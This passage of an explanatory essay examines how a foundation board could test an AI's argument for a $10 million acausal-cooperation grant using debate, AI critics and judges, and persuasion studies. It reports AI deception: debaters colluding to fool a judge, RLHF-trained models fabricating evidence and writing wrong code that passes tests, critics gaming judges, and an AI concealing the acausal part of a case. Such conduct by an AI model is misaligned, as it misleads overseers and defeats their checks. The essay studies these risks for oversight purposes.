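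An argument is stable if its conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. A number called ρ (rho) measures stability. If the probability of error in each subclaim is at most ε, the probability of error in the conclusion is at most ρ × ε. Suppose two thirds of all studies find that a drug works. The majority will change only if about a quarter or more of those favorable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4, whether there are 30 studies or 3,000.

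The foundation's argument does much worse, since all ten steps must be true. If each has a 10 percent chance of being false, the conclusion could be certain to be false, as in the earlier example where exactly one step fails, so ρ is 10. Counting only steps 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8, as before, lowers ρ to 5. The theory allows such an argument, but the new rules then have no real advantage. In a single round with ten subclaims and a ρ of 10, getting a useful training signal takes about as many debates as it would if Bob attacked subclaims at random.

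The size of the grant is also unstable in the ordinary sense. In the earlier sensitivity test, a modest change in the ratio between two correlations turned the $10 million grant from a gain into a loss.

The AI could try to make its argument more stable. Brown-Cohen and Irving explain in their summary of the work, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), that this is always possible when enough independent pieces of evidence support the basic claims. Step 6 has some of this structure, because either EDT or functional decision theory might support it, while Step 5 depends mostly on one line of reasoning, that the argument for cooperating is much the same whatever one's values are. Brown-Cohen and Irving also doubt that a human judge could always tell whether three pieces of evidence are independent.

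Two other requirements of the theory are even harder to meet here. The prover has to know whether each subclaim is true, but on step 5 even Finnveden can only guess. The judge has to correctly decide the last question the debate reaches, and for step 6 that may be a question on which intuitions conflict.

### Objections to the guarantee

When a true claim has no stable argument, the rules favor rejecting it. Beth Barnes, in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, praised the mathematics but thought it shouldn't change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments, since anybody can avoid accepting them by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She had wanted a way to tell them apart from honest arguments that are long and complicated, and she didn't think the new rules did that for her original examples. Jacob Pfau, another researcher, replied that most people who knew about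 the problem should find the result significant, because it shows that obfuscation can keep the honest side from winning but doesn't let the dishonest side win.

Barnes also said that the stability condition, as originally defined, ruled out any argument in which errors add up, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later found a mistake in their main theorem and corrected the definition. Under the new definition, such an argument's instability is only as large as its number of steps.

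Another commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving answered that the proof assumes the two models are similar, and that a stronger prover could find arguments that a weaker estimator couldn't handle. When someone else asked about systematically biased judges, he agreed that this was a big issue. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out what it would take to show that an AI trained by debate is safe, lists stability and good human input among its assumptions.

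Irving's answer suggests that the board should make its AI debate a copy of itself. But a copy will tend to have the same blind spots. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) also notes that debate assumes the two AIs really oppose each other, and that advanced ones might collaborate to deceive the judge. The risk seems greater than usual here, because the foundation's AI has just argued that agents who reason alike should cooperate without communicating. If it believes this and wants the grant approved, its copy may not argue hard against it. The board could hold a second debate against an AI from another company, though that opponent may be weaker.

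Even if the game rewards honesty, an AI might not learn to play it well. In the symposium paper *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models as prover and estimator on questions about long passages, with larger models judging the final subclaims. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 percent, and the prover's rewards were mostly negative. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to one half.

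Guan and Hou call these failures structural but don't think they refute the theory. The models were tiny by current standards (1 to 8 billion parameters), the debates were shallow, and none of the tests involved an obfuscated argument, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a leading model would learn. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) makes the broader point that theorists have mostly asked which answers a debate could certify, and should ask which ones an AI could learn to give.

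More encouragingly, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate made AIs less likely to earn rewards by exploiting flaws in how the judge scores them. The judge was instructed to mark a solution as incorrect if it relies on an advanced result without proving it, because the AI might have made the result up. The same instruction would be useful to a board.

### Experiments with human judges

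Most experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The foundation's board currently has this arrangement. In most of the experiments, the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. In the early results that Zhang and colleagues summarize, judges did worse with a consultant than with two debaters, often because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

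The early studies used reading comprehension. The debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't see, which stood in for the knowledge that an advanced AI has and a person lacks. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the judge had to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges chose the wrong answer in 22 percent of consultancies and 12 percent of debates. Most mistakes in the debates happened because the honest debater chose poor quotations, sometimes overlooking one that would have shown which answer was right.

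Two later studies tested whether debate can change the minds of people who start with a mistaken belief. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. They judged 121 factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Each session had three rounds, and the AIs could cite sources. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In their main test, each participant read one debate, with three statements of up to 100 words from each side.

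| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, debate's advantage over consultancy came mainly from people with mainstream views. Their final accuracy was 71 percent after a debate and 56 percent after a consultancy. Among skeptics, the gap was about 5 points and could have been due to chance. The most worrying result for a board is that only 49 percent of people who were right at first were still right after a consultant argued for the wrong answer.

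The result from Carro and colleagues is weaker than it looks. The debate group started well below the 50 percent that guessing would give, so it had more room to improve. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had 92 people and the consultancy group had 80. With groups this small, the 9-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance, although the debate group's improvement was statistically significant.

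When Carro and colleagues had groups vote after a debate and gave more weight to confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Having people discuss the debate with each other before answering again did not improve accuracy. A board that uses debate should therefore probably have its members record their votes before they talk.

Barnes wants experiments to test whether judges get the correct answer very reliably, not whether debate beats another method by a statistically significant margin. None of these figures comes close to her standard. Suppose, as before, that one in five arguments is sound, and that debate lets a board correctly judge 70 percent of the sound arguments and 70 percent of the unsound ones. Out of 100 arguments, the board will approve 14 of the 20 sound ones and 24 of the 80 unsound ones, so most of its approvals will be mistakes.

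### Experiments with AI judges

An AI could judge far more debates than a board has time for, but the results for AI judges are mixed. One reason is that the early experiments hid a text from the judge, so debate may have helped mainly by getting the debaters to reveal it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues that extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic, where debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy.

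In their own experiments, Elasky and colleagues showed the judge everything. One AI solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution, and a critic said whether it agreed. The comparison is fairer than one in which the consultant has to lie half the time, because neither AI had to defend an answer it judged to be wrong. They tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. In three pairs, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, debate made no difference.

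Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the pairs where debate failed, the judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. It had started to summarize the critic instead. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a single written critique may help nearly as much as a full debate.

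The foundation's board could easily make the same mistake as that judge, because summarizing the arguments of two confident AIs is much less work than checking them. The other condition is hard to verify, because people can count how often the critic is right on programming problems but not on step 6.

Carro and colleagues found that a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. The researchers also had panels of AI judges discuss a debate, after instructing some judges to hold a true belief about the topic and others a false one. When all the judges were copies of one model, those in the minority tended to give in, and did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In panels of different models, judges in the minority gave in more often when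 they were wrong. Making three copies reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49 to 44 percent.

### When both sides have a case

All these experiments used questions with known answers so that researchers could score the judges. The nearest published test without an answer key appears to be *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), which used subjective questions. It measured the AIs' beliefs before the debates and let them choose a side. They were more persuasive when defending what they believed, although their arguments for the other side got higher ratings in direct comparisons. When the debaters spoke in turn, whoever spoke second had a significant advantage. Since the questions had no right answers, the experiment couldn't show whether debate led anyone toward the truth.

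These findings suggest that a debate about step 6 could favor one side for reasons unrelated to its merits. In the evaluations that Kundu and colleagues cite, more capable models tend to lean toward EDT. An AI that leans that way may argue better for EDT than for CDT, even if both theories are equally defensible.

Suppose two AIs debate the step anyway. The defender cites Ahmed's two bets as a case against CDT, and the opponent answers with John and his captors as a case against EDT. They then argue about whether functional decision theory supports the step.

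Lies are harder to defend than to refute, but that doesn't help the judge here because neither AI has lied. The board might change its mind after each statement, as the judge of the vacation debate might have. That debate could end with one side conceding, but here neither side has to, and the result may depend on the length limit or on which example a board member finds more striking. Irving and colleagues thought someone could easily believe that debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They worried that people whose first moral reaction was wrong might not be persuadable.

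Their rules do allow an answer that suits step 6, which is that the question can't be settled. The judge should reward a debater who defends this answer successfully, and the other AI can then win only by producing a consideration that settles the question. Without this option, the board would have to pick a winner even when the most accurate answer may be that the question isn't settled yet.

The board can also choose narrower questions that have answers. A debate on "Is EDT correct?" probably won't settle the question, but "Does the calculation in step 8 assume that we are equally correlated with agents who don't share our values?" should be easy to decide once someone has pointed to the relevant line. Debate should work best on questions like this, which cover some of the most serious faults the AI's argument could have.

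Researchers could test debates about philosophy with a method that Pfau suggests for mathematics. The debaters see a textbook's proof, and the judge, who can't see it, has to decide whether the proof uses a certain theorem. The question has a correct answer, but the debaters have to argue about what would make a proof natural or clear. Similarly, debaters could read a paper on decision theory and argue about whether its author accepts a particular objection. This would measure how well non-experts follow such debates without requiring anyone to know which decision theory is right.

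For step 6 itself, the board could at least check whether the verdict is consistent. It could repeat the debate in front of different members, with the AIs swapping sides and the speaking order reversed. If the verdict changes depending on who speaks first or which AI argues which side, the board should record the step as unsettled.

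## Using AI critics and AI judges

The board may not need a full debate, because in Elasky and colleagues' experiments almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. An AI can write a first statement against each of the ten steps in a few minutes. The board would then have many objections and no good way to tell which ones matter. It could ask another AI to judge them, but this helps only if that AI can tell a good philosophical objection from a bad one.

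### Rating an objection when nobody knows the answer

Researchers measure this ability with a dataset called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). Each entry pairs a position, such as a case for a moral theory or a voting system, with a critique of it. Experts rate the critique without having to decide whether the position is true. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. Decision theory is one of the dataset's main topics.

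Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales.

| Scale | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would fall if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it has no bearing on the position |
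| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one problem |
| Overall | How good it is, starting from centrality times strength |

Suppose a position says that Z is true if either X or Y is, and gives each an independent 50 percent chance. Z is then 75 percent likely. Refuting X would lower that to 50 percent, a drop of one third, so an attack on X alone has a centrality of about one third. An attack on step 5 of the foundation's case has a centrality of 1, because the argument fails without that step. The story of John and his captors scores lower as an attack on step 6, because it targets EDT, and functional decision theory might support the step instead.

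Under the rubric, a critique earns no credit for strength by reporting that most philosophers disagree with the position, or by complaining that the position doesn't justify its claims without saying which claim is suspect. If a position is ambiguous, raters mainly consider the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. A critic of step 4 would therefore have to address every reasonable meaning of "counterpart", unless the board has already fixed one.

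If someone fully accepted step 5, a critique with a centrality of 1 and a strength of 0.65 should lower their confidence in it to 35 percent. In the square-root model, that cuts the best grant from $10 million to about $1.3 million. But Cooper and colleagues found it hard to rate strength precisely in the middle of the scale, where raters could differ by almost 0.3 without finding any concrete reason. The best grant would be $2.7 million at a strength of 0.5 and $0.44 million at a strength of 0.8.

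### How far the raters agree

Emery Cooper, a researcher at Redwood Research, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, so about two thirds of the ratings are hers. To find out whether other people would agree with her, Cooper and three other raters scored the same 52 critiques without seeing one another's ratings, and two more scored some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours discussing the results. They were supposed to change a rating only because of an argument, not just because the others disagreed.

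On a measure that combines the scales, raters' first scores differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13 on average, depending on the rater. GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.17. The raters also largely agreed on how strong one critique was, despite holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. That is encouraging for a board that has to judge objections to step 6, though it is only one critique.

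Three disagreements remained large. One was about a critique of the claim that poverty doesn't limit people's freedom, because only other people's interference can. According to the critique, this view oddly implies that someone born without legs is free to walk, while someone whose government removed their legs at birth is not. Four raters gave the critique overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, largely because they disagreed about how compelling the comparison was. Ahmed's two bets and John's captors also depend on how compelling readers find them, so careful reviewers will probably disagree about those too.

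Cooper and colleagues concede that other raters might have produced different results. This matters more than usual for the foundation because the raters include Oesterheld, who proposed ECL, and Finnveden, who has written about it at length. An AI judge that closely matches their ratings could also share any blind spots they have about ECL. The board could have a few defenders of CDT rate some of the same objections and see whether they agree with the original raters.

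### A worthless objection that a model praised

Philosophers often say that no conclusion about what ought to be the case follows from premises that only describe what is. One of the positions in LMCA claims to refute this:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid, and both premises look like descriptions, one of a person's belief and the other of how reliable her beliefs are.

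One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because premise 1 only describes what Aunt Dahlia thinks, and someone who believes that nobody ought to do anything could accept it. A better critique is that the argument works only if premise 2 includes a moral claim, that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do.

Three human raters gave the first critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and the second one 0.95, 1 and 1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9 and called it excellent. The model's reasoning included the point that premise 1 is grammatically a description, but also the claim that it contains a hidden "ought" anyway. Cooper and colleagues consider this a typical failure, in which a model reaches a verdict with little reasoning. Showing the model some rated examples first made its reasoning more thorough and prevented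 some of these mistakes.

A critic of the foundation's case could go wrong in the same way by objecting that step 4 assumes the board can influence distant agents. Step 4 claims only that the board's approval would be evidence, so the objection has no strength, even though it is clear, attacks a step the argument needs, and may match what a skeptical board member was already thinking.

### What the best models can do

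Claude Opus 4 is an old model, and its successors are better judges. Cooper and colleagues' Conceptual Reasoning Index combines LMCA, weighted at 60 percent, with DTBench and a test called ACCoRD, weighted at 20 percent each. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1.

The highest realistic score is about 91 rather than 100, because human ratings are noisy. A model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI. Cooper and colleagues estimate that a perfect judge would score about 85 on LMCA. With full marks on the other two tests, its combined score would be 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

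Scores had been rising fairly steadily since late 2024, so the leading models have probably passed 73.6 by now. A model's general reputation for ability is only a rough guide to its score on this index, though. Claude Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many other tests but not on this one.

Models do much better on DTBench. Epoch AI reports that Claude Fable 5 answered 98 percent of the scored questions correctly, while random guessing would get 40 percent. The board can therefore be fairly confident in such a model's answers about what EDT implies in a game between two copies. Step 5 is harder because it concerns agents who are only similar, and DTBench mostly covers accurate predictors and copies or near-copies.

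ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) tests whether a model's opinions are consistent with each other. For example, the researchers ask one instance of a model for the probability of A, and another instance for the probability that A and B are both true. The second probability should be no higher than the first. They also ask for rankings of preferences. Models generated nearly 14,000 of these constraints, of 18 types, but only the 567 that the researchers checked themselves count toward the index.

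The board can run a similar test on its own AI, using a fresh conversation for each question. Suppose one instance gives step 4 a probability of 70 percent and another gives step 5 a probability of 80 percent. Step 5 contains step 4, so it can't be more likely, and at least one of these numbers is wrong. The AI might also give step 5 a probability of 60 percent, step 6 a probability of 50 percent if step 5 is true, and both together 45 percent, when the last figure should be the product of the first two, 30 percent.

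A board that finds many such conflicts shouldn't rely on the AI's probabilities for those steps. Finding none is weaker evidence in the AI's favor, because an AI could make up a probability of 90 percent for step 5 and still be consistent by giving its denial 10 percent.

### Skill is different from opinion

A model can get nearly everything right on DTBench and still favor either EDT or CDT, since the questions about attitudes don't count toward the score. Which one it favors may depend on how its developer trained it.

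Researchers demonstrated this by having the AI model Kimi K2.6 play prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. A lone defector got 2 points and a lone cooperator lost 1. The model made 16 attempts at each version of the game. The researchers graded each attempt by its expected average score against the other 15, then reinforced the attempts that scored above the group's average.

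Suppose eight attempts cooperate and eight defect. Each cooperating attempt faces seven cooperators and eight defectors, so it averages (7 − 8) / 15, or about −0.07 points. Each defecting attempt faces eight cooperators and seven defectors, so it averages 16 / 15, or about 1.07. Training therefore favors defection and the reasoning that led to it. The same is true for any mixture of cooperators and defectors, even though the copies would all do better if they all cooperated.

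After 70 rounds of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 of its answers moved from EDT's recommendation to CDT's, and two moved the other way. The researchers designed the experiment to make the effect easy to see. They think companies are very unlikely to train models on exactly this game, and that other training might easily override the effect.

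The experiment still gives the board a reason not to count AIs' votes on step 6, which might rest on functional decision theory. When the same researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the correct decision theory, each named that theory 100 times out of 100. This agreement is weaker evidence than 200 independent opinions would be, because repeated answers from one model aren't independent and the two companies may have trained their models on much of the same writing.

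A model's preference may also not follow from any theory. In an informal test in early 2026, seven models from seven companies all chose only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. The tester then changed the large prize from $1,000,000 to $1,001. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, a player who takes only the closed box can now expect about $991, and one who takes both can expect about $1,010. EDT and CDT therefore both recommend taking both boxes. DeepSeek's model did this calculation and switched to both boxes. xAI's Grok 4 got the same numbers but still chose only the closed box.

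### Judges that accept too much

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to improve a fairly small model, Qwen 3.6-27B, by training it on LMCA's ratings. Before training, the model's ratings were far too high. The table covers critiques in one test set that the human expert rated 0.1 or lower.

| Who wrote the worthless critique | Number | Model's average score | Share it scored 0.9 or higher | Same share after training |
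|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| A person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained judge may have mistaken fluent, confident writing for good reasoning. Another possible explanation is that LMCA used AI judges to select some of its model-written critiques, so the dataset may contain an unusual number that such judges overrate. Either way, a board that uses AI critics will mostly be judging model-written objections, the kind on which this judge did worst.

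Rewriting the objections in plainer English probably won't fix the problem, because even before training, the judge gave reworded critiques almost the same scores as the originals. Training on expert ratings helped much more, and closed about half the gap between the judge and Claude Opus 4.8 in ranking critiques of the same position. The improvement remained when the critiques were reworded, so the judge hadn't just memorized phrases. The improvement was less consistent when they were translated into Mandarin.

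Someone could next train a critic to get high scores from such a judge. The researchers expect the critic to find many ways to exploit the judge's weaknesses without reasoning any better. If the board's AI was trained this way, a high score from the same judge would be little evidence that it reasons well.

Larger models can be too generous as well. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had models imitate a common exercise in philosophy, in which one instance of a model attacks a definition with a counterexample, another repairs the definition, and they repeat. The researchers, three philosophy graduate students and Claude Opus 4.5 then judged 60 counterexamples that Opus had written. The people accepted 32 percent on average, and Opus accepted 60 percent. Opus accepted the counterexample in 96 of the 108 cases where it and a person disagreed.

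Everyone agreed about some cases. For example, they all accepted that a stressed professional can play poker without enjoying it, which refutes the definition "A game is an activity done for fun." Children's make-believe with no fixed rules was offered as a counterexample to a later definition. Four of the five people rejected it because they didn't consider make-believe a game. Opus accepted it, partly because psychologists and game theorists call it one. That appeal to authority would earn no credit under LMCA's rubric. People also disagreed with each other, and any two raters agreed on between 57 and 78 percent of the cases.

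The counterexamples got worse as the exercise was repeated. Opus, a lenient judge, accepted 69 percent of its own first counterexamples as valid, but no more than 30 percent by the sixth round. In longer runs with a mixture of models, definitions grew from an average of 11 words to 95 and stopped getting more accurate after the second round. The models were revising definitions to answer objections that were mostly wrong.

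The same thing could happen to the definition of "counterpart". A critic objects that a near-copy of the board with different information isn't a counterpart, so the AI adds an exception, and the critic then attacks the exception. After ten rounds, the board would have a paragraph-long definition that few members could apply to step 5. The board would do better to stop after a round or two and have a person confirm that an objection is valid before anyone revises the definition.

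### Running critics on the ten steps

The board should ask for the strongest single objection to each step, because an AI asked for ten will probably pad the list. It should also ask for the strongest objection to each "therefore", since the conclusion may not follow even if every premise is true. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes a prototype called Pensatura that stores an argument's premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion. That claim can have its own objections.

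An AI judge from a different developer can then score each objection on LMCA's scales, after seeing the rubric and a few rated examples. Cooper and colleagues report that this method produces fairly accurate ratings of new critiques. Board members should read the high-scoring objections themselves, along with a few low-scoring ones in case the judge missed something.

Using critics from several developers should help too, because they are less likely to share every blind spot. In Drucker and Mahowald's study, though, Opus rated only 21 percent of the counterexamples valid when models from three developers took turns, compared with 36 percent when Opus worked alone. The mixed group also included older, weaker models and ran for 50 rounds instead of 10, which probably explains much of the difference. The foundation's critics can each work alone on the original text instead of taking turns,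 so that one critic's bad objection doesn't mislead the others.

Before relying on any of these AIs, the board should test them on planted errors. Someone who understands the argument can prepare altered versions of its steps to test the critics, and objections of known quality to test the judges.

| Planted item | What a good critic or judge should do |
|---|---|
| The argument with step 5 removed | The critic notices that nothing connects the board's choice to agents with other values. |
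| Step 7 with a best share of 20 percent, at a probability of one quarter and square-root returns | The critic redoes the sum and gets 10 percent. |
| The objection that step 4 assumes the board can influence distant agents | The judge gives it a very low score. |
| The objection that most specialists in decision theory would take both boxes | The judge gives it no credit as an argument against step 6, though the board may still count expert opinion as evidence. |
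| The objection that the board's choice is evidence mainly about agents who share its values | The judge treats it as a serious problem for step 5. |

The test must include sound steps as well, because a critic that objects to everything will catch every planted error. Suppose a critic flags 16 of 20 flawed steps and 8 of 20 sound ones. If one step in ten is flawed in real arguments, then out of 100 steps it will flag 8 flawed ones and 36 sound ones, so only 18 percent of its objections will be correct. With just 20 flawed steps in the test, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 58 to 92 percent.

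The board can confidently plant errors in arithmetic and logic because it knows the correct version. It can also plant objections that misread a step, as the first critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument did. But it can't plant a wrong answer to whether EDT is correct, because it doesn't know the right one, so even an excellent test result wouldn't show whether a critic is right about step 6.

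## Guarding against persuasive but unsound arguments

People cast the vote regardless of what the AI critics report, and an AI can win their approval with an unsound argument without trying to deceive anyone. Developers often train language models on human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Raters approve some wrong answers because they look right, and the training reinforces whatever made them look right.

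On most subjects, outcomes eventually expose some mistakes, as when a program crashes or a patient fails to recover. An AI that learned from people's approval of acausal arguments would get no such correction, because nobody can observe what the counterparts do. Suppose it can find ten arguments for a grant, only one of which is sound, and readers find all ten about equally convincing. If it submits the one its readers like best, then even without any lying, that argument will be unsound nine times out of ten.

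### More convincing without being more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect under ordinary training. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could see the passage. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

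| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval after training | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but they got better at making up evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. Their programs became harder to read and passed the tests students wrote even when the programs were wrong. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones but made more mistakes.

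When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less often. That remedy requires known correct answers, which step 6 doesn't have. The figures don't apply directly here, because the models were small and are now old, and a board can spend weeks on a proposal instead of ten minutes.

Later work with larger models found a similar tension between persuading people and informing them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people. In one experiment, they generated at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one a second model predicted would be most persuasive. With two open models, this moved people's opinions 2.3 points further on a 100-point scale and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

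Of the eight prompts tested, the one asking the model to argue with facts and evidence was the most persuasive, but it reduced accuracy. Under that prompt, only 62 percent of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other prompts. Conversations in the most persuasive conditions contained about 22 checkable claims, 30 percent of them inaccurate, compared with averages of about 6 claims and 16 percent across all conditions.

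Models seem to persuade people by making more claims, and they become less accurate as they do, so the false claims were probably a side effect. When the researchers told one model to invent evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

### How far one conversation can move people

The board's AI may well be a better persuader than anyone the members have met. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AIs with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, talked for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. They shifted ratings 8.3 points more than a conversation on a neutral topic did, and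 the AIs shifted ratings 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Another experiment was closer to the foundation's situation because it involved giving money away. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and an AI raised it by about 21 pence.

The AIs' advantage came largely from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. Participants also couldn't tell when they were hearing falsehoods. Whether they thought a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

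Covert persuasion seems much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One chatbot argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, without telling them it was doing so. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point over eight weeks, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since chatbots can't force anyone into such a conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that the large effects in studies haven't appeared in the real world.

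This is less reassuring for a foundation than for a democracy. Voters can stop talking to an AI, but board members have to hear its case because approving grants is their job. A board meeting about the $10 million looks more like the single open conversation than the eight weeks of covert persuasion.

None of these experiments tested an acausal argument, which could be easier or harder for an AI to sell to non-experts. The AIs' lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, so a board that has never heard of decision correlation may be especially easy for an AI to persuade. But many people would change their minds about a tax more readily than they would give away $10 million for the sake of distant civilizations.

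### Refusing an argument one can't fault

A wrong explanation from an AI can leave people worse at judging a claim than no help at all. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge tricky factual claims with different kinds of help. People who saw only the claims were right 59 percent of the time, and people who also read ChatGPT's explanations were right 74 percent of the time. But on claims where ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, people who read it were right only 35 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for those who saw only the claims. Some said they had trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

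The explanations helped overall because 78 percent of them reached the right answer. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for AI explanations of step 5. Giving people explanations for both sides reduced their reliance on wrong ones, but they did no better than people who read Wikipedia passages. Reading the passages took about two and a half times as long as reading a single explanation. The board can read up on cosmology in the same way, but no passage settles step 5.

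Perhaps the board should sometimes reject a conclusion even when it can't find a flaw in the argument. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends this in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he read Immanuel Velikovsky's radical rewriting of ancient history, it seemed obviously right, but so did the rebuttals, and then the replies to the rebuttals. Other crackpots convinced him too, although their theories contradicted one another. He decided that in a field like this, his finding an argument convincing was no evidence that it was true, and that he should keep his earlier beliefs.

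Being convinced by an argument multiplies the odds that it is sound by how often sound arguments convince the reader, divided by how often unsound ones do. If one argument in five is sound, the odds start at 1 to 4. For a reader who finds 90 percent of both sound and unsound arguments convincing, the ratio is 1, so the chance that the argument is sound stays at one in five, however convinced the reader feels. If only 30 percent of unsound arguments convinced the reader, the ratio would be 3, and the chance would rise to 43 percent.

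A serious drawback of the policy is that it also blocks conclusions that are surprising and true. If ECL is correct and the AI has a sound argument for it, the board will reject that argument and every improved version. Alexander accepts this for himself, but he is glad that some people never learn to be helpless, since they are the ones who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. He also limits the policy mainly to carefully built arguments in fields he knows little about, and most boards would put acausal cooperation in that category. But he could fall back on what professional historians think, while a board has no comparable consensus to rely on for step 6.

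I think there is a second cost.

 

A board that refuses every acausal argument gives its AI a reason to leave out the acausal part. If the AI learns from the board's approvals, it may start to present the same grant as ordinary conservation work. The board's policy then won't catch an unsound argument whose conclusion looks familiar.

### Arguing the opposite case

Whether the policy suits a board depends on how often sound arguments convince its reviewers, relative to how often unsound ones do. The board can roughly estimate this by having its AI argue both sides.

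Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Nearly 4,000 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with an AI instructed to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The table shows how much participants' belief changed, on a 100-point scale, for three versions of GPT-4o.

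| Version | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
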